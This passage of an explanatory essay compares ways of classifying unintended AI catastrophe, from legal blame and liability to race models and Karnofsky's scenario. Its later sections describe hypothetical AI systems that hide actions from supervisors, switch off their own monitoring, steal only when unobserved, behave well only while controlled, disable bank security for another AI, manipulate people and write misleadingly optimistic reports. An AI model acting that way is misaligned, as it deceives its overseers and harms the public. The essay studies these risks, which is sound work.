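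Researchers at Google DeepMind used categories that are easily confused with these. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how they planned to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. They described four areas of risk:

- In *misuse*, a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
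- In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- In *mistakes*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

"Mistakes" here means mistakes by the AI system, whereas Yampolskiy's "by mistake" refers mainly to mistakes by people. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI system running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. If a training error by the developers had instead given the system a harmful goal, and it knowingly pursued that goal, the result would be misalignment. Shah and colleagues used "knowingly" so broadly that it covers a system whose training has taught it to believe that a harmful action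 is good.

Shah and colleagues expected mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, so they left mistakes out of their plan. They argued that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well where no adversary is involved, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They added that such harm is unlikely partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. This does not imply that human incompetence is a minor source of risk. Many of the errors a developer could make would fall under misalignment in their classification, which they took very seriously, and their argument about safety engineering assumes that developers actually do the testing.

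Shah and colleagues chose their areas to group together dangers that need similar defences. For example, a company defends itself against a hostile user by restricting access, and against a hostile system by monitoring what it does. The grouping therefore depends more on whether the adversary is a person or a machine than on whether the developers were careless. Shah and colleagues said that the areas can overlap and do not cover every danger.

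The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks, such as unemployment and people becoming less able to think for themselves, come from the wide use of AI across society.

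An unintended AI takeover is therefore a malfunction in this scheme, alongside invented legal citations and faulty code. The label makes sense from the developers' point of view, since the system is not doing what they wanted. But a system that hides its plans and evades every attempt to stop it has not broken down as a machine does. In Wisakanto and colleagues' terms, it presents a capability hazard. The category also covers more than error, because Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they thought human control undesirable.

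Bengio and colleagues discussed careless organisations, but not as a separate kind of risk. They held that loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that let it do so. People choose the setting, and competition may push them to spend less on safeguards or to give a system more access than is safe. In this account, a developer's poor judgement makes a malfunction more likely or more damaging, but the malfunction is still attributed to the system.

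### Counting risks by cause

So many classifications now exist that researchers have begun to classify their contents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from published schemes into a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its version of March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To code their causes, Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's pathways, tried them on a sample of the risks, and revised them until they could code the rest. They ended with three questions, each of which also allows the answer "other" for mixed or unclear cases:

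- *Entity*: did a decision or action by a human or by an AI system cause the risk?
- *Intent*: was the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- *Timing*: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Of the 1,480 risks with enough information to code, 35 per cent were intentional, 35 per cent were unintentional and 30 per cent were "other". Documents attributed 42 per cent of these risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and placed 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. In figures that MIT Sloan reported for an earlier version, the split by intent was almost the same (35 per cent intentional and 37 per cent unintentional), but 51 per cent of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans.

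Unintentional risks were attributed to AI systems more often than to humans. The rounded shares add up to about 20 per cent of all coded risks for AI systems and about 9 per cent for humans. The two groups can be hard to tell apart. Slattery and colleagues gave a human's choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause, and an AI system's bias from incomplete training data as an example of an unintentional risk. Both examples could describe the same event, since a system may be biased because a person chose incomplete data.

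The code "intentional" applies to whichever entity the document names as the cause, so it does not necessarily mean malicious. It includes AI systems that pursue harmful goals their developers never wanted. Such risks make up roughly 8 per cent of the total and could still result from the developers' incompetence.

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original document presented it, without trying to infer anyone's real intentions, so the shares show what writers on AI risk have chosen to list. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The team also did not record how likely or severe the risks are. A rude chatbot and the end of humanity could each count as one entry, so the equal shares of intentional and unintentional risks do not mean that the two are equally dangerous.

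The repository also sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. Its "governance failure" category covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI development. A separate category, "competitive dynamics", covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems.

### One event in seven schemes

Suppose a company skips a test to meet a deadline and releases a model that later escapes human control. The test would have shown that the model was hiding some of its actions from its supervisors. Nobody at the company foresaw or wanted the escape.

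| Scheme | Where the event belongs | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before or after deployment | Whether the model became dangerous in training or only in use |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Negligent, preventable, with a fault at the testing stage | The developer did not foresee the escape but could have |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | The developer expected a major impact but no substantial risk |
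| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Organisational risk, AI race or rogue AI | Whether the skipped test, the deadline or the model's behaviour seems most important |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | The model knowingly acted against the developer's intent |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, as a loss of control | The system operates outside anyone's control |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional and before deployment, or AI, intentional and after deployment | Whether the account blames the skipped test or the model |

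The schemes classify the event differently, even given the same facts, because it has several causes and each scheme is based on only some of them. The deadline led the developer to skip the test, so the fault went undiscovered and led to the escape. Scott and Yampolskiy, like Critch and Russell, mostly considered who intended harm and who foresaw it, so for them the main facts are about the developer. Bengio and colleagues mostly considered which part failed, which in this case was the model. Shah and colleagues considered the intent of the user and the AI system, so the developer's carelessness doesn't affect their classification.

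If the developer's managers had read a warning about the model, thought the danger substantial and skipped the test anyway, Critch and Russell's category for the escape would change to willful indifference. Scott and Yampolskiy's "negligent" would no longer apply, because the managers foresaw the danger, and none of their other levels would fit well. Shah and colleagues would still call the event misalignment, and Bengio and colleagues a malfunction. An investigator who used only the last two schemes could describe the escape accurately without recording that anyone had been reckless.

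The classification also depends on the reason for the deadline. If a manager had picked the date to please investors, a different decision by that manager would have prevented the release. But if several rivals were about to release similar models without testing them, more care by one company might only have changed whose model escaped. Shah and colleagues could then reasonably call the event a structural risk also.

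## Is an unintended AI catastrophe an accident, negligence, recklessness or a product of competition?

Scott and Yampolskiy's levels of intention don't cover a company that sees a danger and carries on. Criminal law covers such cases because courts often have to judge people who caused a death without wanting to. How much blame these people deserve depends largely on what they knew and why they went ahead. AI developers often say they go ahead because of their rivals, so judging their blame involves considering the effects of competition.

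### The legal ladder

The *Model Penal Code* defines four guilty states of mind. The American Law Institute published it in 1962 as a model criminal law, and many American states have drawn on it. The table lists the four from most to least blameworthy and adds pure accident, which normally carries no criminal guilt. In each example, the developer's AI system kills people.

| State of mind | Definition | A developer in this position |
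|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | A director orders a model that can spread a pathogen, because he wants people to die |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | Executives sell a model to hospitals although they know it will give some patients fatal doses. They regret the deaths but want the contract |
| Recklessly | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Engineers report a one-in-ten chance that a model will escape control, and executives release it to meet a sales target |
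| Negligently | The person "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" but is not | Nobody reads the test logs, which show the model switching off its own monitoring |
| Pure accident | No reasonable person would have noticed the risk | A company runs every test known to the field, and its model fails in a way nobody had imagined |

The hospital deaths are a known side effect. The executives do not want them, but the law treats people as causing a result knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. A 10 per cent chance of disaster is far from practical certainty, so a developer who accepts that chance would be reckless at most.

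Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk, and both require conduct that is a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. The difference is that the reckless person noticed the risk. A company cannot always escape blame by declining to look, because under another clause of the *Model Penal Code* a person who is aware of a high probability that some fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. If executives think their model is very probably deceiving its testers and cancel the test that would settle the matter, the law may treat them as already knowing about the deception.

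The *Model Penal Code* gives no percentage for a "substantial" risk. *Crime and Culpability* (2009), a work of legal theory, argues that nobody can decide whether a risk is substantial enough without also asking whether it is justified. A surgeon may take a 10 per cent risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but a driver trying to win a bet has no excuse for taking even a much smaller risk of killing someone. On this view, a developer's reasons for building a dangerous system matter as much as the probability of disaster.

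Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used "accident" differently, for harm that somebody foresaw but did not intend, so their accident risks include reckless releases.

### Does "accident" excuse the developer?

AI safety researchers adopted the word "accident" early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for unintended, harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of an AI system. Many later writers divided AI risks into accidents and misuse.

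The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" absolves the people who develop and release the technology. He argued that the word suggests an unpredictable event, when the risk is painfully obvious and people have not taken it seriously enough. He expected developers to be irresponsible, reckless and negligent unless regulators stopped them, and did not think good intentions or a failure to predict the exact fault would excuse them. He thought "misuse" was equally wrong because it suggests a villain who gets what he wants. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but in his view most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

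Several researchers replied that people blame one another for accidents all the time. John Wentworth said he associated the word with industrial accidents, in which somebody typically failed to deal with an obvious risk. Rohin Shah pointed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes imagined a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of a shop. He also pointed out that an American presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

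These examples show that "accident" is compatible with blame, but not how most readers understand the word. Another commenter noted that road safety specialists are abandoning it because it suggests that nobody is at fault. In ordinary use, "accident" covers pure accident, negligence and often recklessness, so readers have to guess which one an author means by "accident risk".

Replacing "accident" with a word for blame creates other difficulties. When one commenter proposed "recklessness", Rob Bensinger answered that an engineer who does not feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. The label could also shift attention from the AI system's properties to developers' psychology. Bensinger himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, since people use the same word for breaking a plate.

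His objection concerns how people would react to a warning, and does not rule out that developers are reckless. A person can meet the legal test for recklessness without feeling reckless. Someone who knows of a serious risk may have grown used to it, or may sincerely believe there are good reasons to take it.

Byrnes also defended the distinction between accident and misuse. He said that many newcomers assume an AI catastrophe must involve someone who wanted it, so researchers need a simple way to describe one that the makers did not want. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word. He later explained that he objected less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to using them as if they covered everything. Byrnes agreed that they do not, and gave the example of a war in which each side's AI system does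 what its generals want and the two together kill everyone. This would be neither an accident in his sense nor misuse, because the systems work as intended and neither side need be a "bad actor".

The dispute was therefore partly about vocabulary, but Krueger also believed that the large majority of existential risk from AI has structural causes, as climate change does. Shah remarked that "structural" suggests that no particular person was in the wrong, and Krueger agreed that this was a good point. He still worried that calling the risk an accident leads people to ask developers to be more careful without noticing the incentives that push them to be less careful.

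### When developers state the risk themselves

Recklessness requires awareness, which is often hard to prove, but in September 2026 staff at the frontier developer Anthropic supplied unusually direct evidence of it. After a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

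These statements make it hard to call a future catastrophe at such a company a pure accident, or its staff merely negligent about the general danger, but they do not prove recklessness.

One reason is that the estimate concerns future systems. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger judged the risk from present models to be low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Releasing a present model might therefore be a low-risk act, but a company could take a long series of such steps towards a system that its own staff consider very dangerous. A court that judged each release separately might find no reckless act before the last one, even if the programme as a whole was reckless.

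The meaning of the number is also uncertain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that, inside an AI laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. However, almost nobody would accept such a chance from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone who cannot rule out a disaster and says "10 per cent" for lack of a better estimate is still aware of a substantial risk. Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. If they were right, the statements would be weaker evidence of recklessness, because the legal test depends on what people actually believe.

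One employee's belief is also not necessarily the company's. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which covers more outcomes than extinction. A company whose chief executive has publicly given such a figure could hardly claim that its leadership was unaware of the danger.

The remaining question is whether the risk is justified. A developer's reasons matter in law, but not in Critch and Russell's category of "willful indifference". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, set out such reasons while speaking only for himself. He argued that a frontier developer can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as showing other companies how to test for danger, publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. A world without Anthropic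 seemed worse to him than the present one. He conceded that frontier developers may do harm by default, since they intensify the race and may eventually release systems that could destroy humanity. He was also less sure than he wanted to be that Anthropic's overall effect was good.

If the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent without a certain careful company and 10 per cent with it, the company would make the world safer by taking part, even though it helped to build something dangerous. But if its arrival made its rivals hurry and the chance rose to 15 per cent, it would make the world less safe. Nobody can measure these effects, and a company has a financial reason to prefer the first estimate. Several companies can also each believe they are safer than the others, though they cannot all be right.

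The researcher who resigned gave a less generous version of the same argument. According to Maxwell, he thought that Anthropic understands the danger but races because it fears less responsible companies, while many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped what is at stake. If he was right, Anthropic's staff are closer to recklessness and OpenAI's to negligence. Because recklessness is more blameworthy, the company that had thought harder about the danger would be judged more harshly, which gives developers a bad reason not to ask their staff to estimate the risk.

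### How much precaution does a developer owe?

Civil courts, which award compensation, use a lower standard than the criminal law's "gross deviation". A company can be liable for negligence because it failed to take a reasonable precaution, whether or not it noticed the risk. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide what is reasonable in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it struck a tanker and sank. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

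B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose that an extra month of testing costs a company $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion blackout from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, so the company has a duty to run the test. It would have no such duty if the test cost $150 million.

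L is enormous when the harm is human extinction. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A precaution that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. The conclusion that developers owe a great deal of precaution therefore doesn't depend on accepting Hubinger's figure.

Developers can answer that B is large too, because delay postpones the benefits of AI. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay would then lead to a million more deaths, one for every 8,000 people alive. Even if we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would lower it by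 80 times that amount. It is harder to say whether a delay by one company would lower the risk at all if its rivals carried on.

### Why liability weakens as the disaster grows

The Hand formula describes what a company ought to do. The threat of a lawsuit gives it a financial reason to comply, but only up to the amount that victims could collect.

A company worth $1 trillion might have a model that could cause $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowered the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to the public. The company cannot pay out more than it has, so the same precaution would save it at most $10 billion in expected damages. If the precaution cost $30 billion, the company would have a duty to take it under the formula but would save money by leaving it out.

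After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages, so the expected damages are zero, however probable extinction is. A company that considered only lawsuits would therefore spend money to prevent a blackout but not to prevent extinction.

Executives have another reason for caution, since they and their families would die too. But they would be risking eight billion other lives as well, and they would collect most of the profits if the gamble succeeded. Courts can still act before a catastrophe. Victims of smaller failures can sue, and many legal systems punish people who recklessly endanger others even if nobody is hurt, though an endangerment case would need a judge to accept evidence about a disaster that had not occurred.

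### Careful people with careless rivals

The legal ladder and the Hand formula both apply to one person or company at a time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this focus can miss the main cause. People who think in terms of misuse will try to change the malicious user, and those who think in terms of accidents will try to make the engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Yet in many situations the risk would stay much the same even if any one person behaved better. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

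Their example was the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018, which Scott and Yampolskiy had classed as negligent. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

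More skilful engineers might have built a less sensitive brake, and more cautious ones might have left it on. But the pressure explains why people who knew how to make the car stop turned the brake off. Both "structural" and "negligent" reasonably describe the crash, because people still make choices when they respond to incentives. If the engineers understood the danger, "reckless" may be more accurate than "negligent".

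*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divided structural risks into three overlapping kinds. First, existing structures can make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a misaligned model before testing it thoroughly. Second, AI can change society in dangerous ways, for example by making it easier for an attacker to design a biological weapon. In the third kind, causes reinforce one another. Companies release systems sooner to stay ahead, states invest more because they fear their rivals, and that investment further speeds up the commercial race. Kilian acknowledged that it is hard to determine which came first.

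A broad definition can make "structural" almost meaningless. Kilian noted that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural, and nearly every human decision has social causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests keeping the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but acknowledges that the category's boundaries would be vague. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is more useful in practice: if better behaviour by one company would leave the risk roughly unchanged, blaming that company will not reduce the risk much.

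Pressure can also come from inside an organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process. The title refers to people gradually accepting departures from safe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Employees may then carefully follow rules that no longer protect anyone.

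AI developers themselves now point to competition as a constraint. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic had called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause together (Quartz, 2026). These appeals support the structural explanation, that competition drives the risk, though companies also benefit if people believe it.

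Governments face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained a speed advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

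### A model of the race

In an early mathematical model of this problem, the philosophers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

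c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else finishes first.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Differences in capability usually decide the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overtake its rivals by skimping on safety.

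Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three levels of information. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and there are n teams, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams start at a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Each win is worth 0.9, so the team gains about 0.009. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from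 another cut are both 0.005.

This leaves both teams worse off. At complete safety, each would win the race half the time and succeed whenever it won, for an expected value of 0.5. At equilibrium, each still wins half the time but succeeds in only half of those cases, for an expected value of 0.25. Neither team can do better by returning to complete safety alone, because it would then usually lose the race.

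More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e × n − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses

s = gap / e

or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and would find the gamble worthwhile. With a gap of 0.9, the leader can be much safer and the chance of disaster falls to 10 per cent.

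Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

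In these examples, adding teams raises the risk, and reducing enmity or making capability more important lowers it. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. This is because weak teams take the risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These percentages follow from the chosen numbers and do not estimate the danger from real companies. The model has one race with one winner, and no regulators, customers or public opinion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero, which assumes that it harms them all equally. That assumption fits extinction, but not a smaller disaster that ruins only the company responsible.

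In later models, developers may race however large the danger is, although they are commonly expected to hold back once the possible catastrophe is bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a laboratory expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival builds the system, the loss cancels out when it compares racing with holding back. It then decides by comparing the rewards of winning and losing. The loss would not cancel if holding back made a catastrophe less likely, for instance because the rival slowed down too.

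*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk of one grows as the leading firm's capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle. For one starting position, and under a condition on how firms value future profits, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as quickly as AI can.

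*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a race between three laboratories with a rule that binds all three. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75 per cent, it remains 75 per cent under racing but falls to 5.8 per cent under the rule. If it is assumed to be 25 per cent, the figures are 25 and 3.8 per cent. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, which are well above the medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. In both cases, though, the rule makes the laboratories much safer than any of them could make itself by acting alone.

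### Separating incompetence from incentives

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is and calculates correctly, yet still accepts a large chance of disaster. Wiser staff with the same aims would make the same choices. If the two teams merged, they would have no competitor and therefore no reason to cut safety. Incentives alone can thus produce an unwanted catastrophe, at least in theory.

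Real cases are harder to classify because competition can make developers less competent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who hurry have less time for safety research at each level of capability, and find it harder to hold back when a system becomes too dangerous. An engineer might miss a fault because nobody had yet invented the test that would reveal it. An investigator could call this a lack of knowledge, although the company might have gained that knowledge by waiting a year.

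Incompetence can also create a race or make one worse. In the version of the model where everyone knows all the capabilities, a leader with a gap of 0.9 can choose a safety level of 0.9. If it wrongly believed the gap was 0.2, it would choose 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 80 per cent. The company would have a real incentive to stay ahead, but it would have misjudged its rival.

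An investigator can sometimes distinguish carelessness from competition by asking what would have happened if only one of them had changed. If a company skipped a cheap test that would not have delayed its release, carelessness explains the decision much better than competition does. If it skipped a six-month test while an equally dangerous rival was a week behind, a more careful company might have lost the race without making anyone safer. Most decisions at a frontier developer probably lie between these examples, and to judge them an outsider would need to know how close the rivals were.

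Competition also does not excuse the people who govern AI. A legislature that can bind every developer in its country but ignores clear warnings is incompetent, even if each developer behaves as well as its position allows. Blame is harder to assign between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that no legitimate authority stands above states to impose a common rule, so each government can make the same excuse as each company. States have sometimes overcome this problem by treaty, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but every important party has to agree, which no single government can ensure, however competent it is.

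## How could a careless mistake become an irreversible catastrophe?

People can repair most mistakes. A company can withdraw a faulty product, compensate its customers and sell a better one. A mistake in AI development would become existential only if it did enormous harm and left people unable to repair it.

In 1982, NASA lost the Viking 1 Mars lander to a mistake that also destroyed the means of correcting it. Engineers had sent new software to protect the lander's ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, retold the story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He argued that a clever repair mechanism doesn't change the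 fact that a machine is far away.

For an AI system to put humanity in a similar position, people would have to overlook a dangerous ability or aim, trust a misleading test, give the system wide access and respond too late to recover. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) tells a fictional story that follows roughly this order. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to make such a failure easier to picture. He assumed that the world did little to prepare, and thought the details were very unlikely to come true.

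### A dangerous aim goes unnoticed

In Karnofsky's story, the trouble begins with AI systems too weak to threaten anyone. Customer-service chatbots give false information, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. Companies penalise this behaviour in training, and it becomes much rarer. Some observers conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe, because nobody will buy an unsafe product.

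Companies later use the same method on much more capable systems with open-ended tasks, such as finding a profitable trading strategy. Some systems fake data to make their research look better, and others break into bank accounts. The companies penalise whatever they catch. But a system can avoid the penalty either by not stealing or by stealing only when nobody will find out, and the second policy favours a system that plans far ahead and waits for its chance. The companies may therefore train a more dangerous aim while trying to stop the misconduct, and their safety record will improve because they detect fewer incidents.

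Karnofsky acknowledged that his argument was not "anywhere near watertight" and that such training might work. The danger at this point is that developers cannot tell whether it has worked.

A competent developer would try to find the cause of each incident before training the behaviour away. In the story, specialists spend a week examining a system that stole money and still cannot explain why. Karnofsky hoped that researchers would learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, which he called "digital neuroscience", or would build systems with deliberately limited knowledge or short-term aims. He wanted them to do this work early, so that a cautious employee could ask for a few cheap extra tests instead of a halt that might last for years.

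### A test gives false reassurance

Karnofsky named four reasons why a good test result might mislead:

- *The Lance Armstrong problem*: a system may be safe or may be good at hiding what it does, as the cyclist hid his doping for years.
- *The King Lear problem*: a system may behave well while people have power over it and badly once it has power over them. In Shakespeare's play, two daughters flatter the king until he gives up his throne.
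- *The lab mice problem*: present systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers need to study.
- *The first contact problem*: systems far abler than humans would be unlike anything people have dealt with before.

Developers can also discount a test that does reveal danger. In one scene, a developer wants to build a model ten times larger and points to a chart showing that incidents are falling. A colleague answers that more capable systems would also be better at avoiding detection. The developer won't slow down without evidence of danger, but the colleague wants evidence of safety before they continue. The colleague then asks for regulation, tighter security and a bigger budget for safety research, and the developer refuses each request because rivals would get ahead.

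Competent developers would settle this argument before seeing the results. Karnofsky suggested that companies agree in advance that certain evidence is not good enough to show that a system is safe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise recommends that developers announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a stronger response and what security measures would follow. A company could still break such a promise, but outsiders could see that it had.

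### The system gets wide access

A dangerous AI system can do little harm on an isolated computer. But in Karnofsky's story, companies and governments gradually let AI systems manage money, draft laws and direct fleets of drones, and AI systems build and train many of the other systems. Nobody decides to give them control of the world, but each step seems reasonable to whoever takes it because the systems perform well and competitors already use them.

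*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar handover without deliberate deception. Developers train systems to do what human judges approve of, but the judges can assess only short-term results. The systems behave well over periods of less than about a year while society is working normally. Nobody knows what they would do over longer periods or in a crisis.

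A competent organisation would give an AI system more access only when it had evidence that this was safe. A bank, for example, might let a system propose transfers for a year before letting it make them, and keep staff who could do the work without it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that developers often keep the habits of consumer software, where failures cause inconvenience, even though AI systems increasingly control critical infrastructure. Karnofsky also wanted strong security against theft, because one company's restrictions achieve little if a less careful group steals its model.

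### The response comes too late

The warnings in Karnofsky's story eventually become hard to miss. Researchers who examine AI systems at random often find signs that the systems seek power whenever they can get away with it. AI systems inside a bank switch off its security so that another AI system can rob it. A new AI rights party takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems bribed or manipulated the party's members.

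People around the world demand a halt, but others call the incidents anomalies or insist that their country must stay ahead. Experts disagree about how to interpret the systems' aims. By the time investigators have diagnosed one incident, developers have made the system behind it much more capable.

The LessWrong post gives several reasons why people might not be able to simply switch the systems off. Events could move too fast, and society could depend on AI so heavily that removing it would be as hard as ending the use of fossil fuels. The most serious obstacle, according to the post, is that people would struggle to tell that anything was wrong. A system could mislead them even without a plan for world domination, for example by making a progress report sound too optimistic, or by reporting a fault and adding that everything was under control.

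Delay can make a rogue system a much larger problem. Suppose that one controls ten computers and doubles that number every week. A government would have to deal with 160 computers if it acted after four weeks, and more than ten million if it acted after 20.

Competent governments and companies would therefore prepare their response before they needed it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that very rapid AI progress would leave less time to adapt, and recommends emergency plans that cover loss of control. China's emergency law, which the 2025 paper on frontier safety policies takes as a model, divides the work into preparedness, early warning, response and recovery. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also raises the question of what backup exists for carrying out an emergency plan. A backup would be essential if the rogue system controlled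 the ordinary communication channels.

### Recovery becomes impossible

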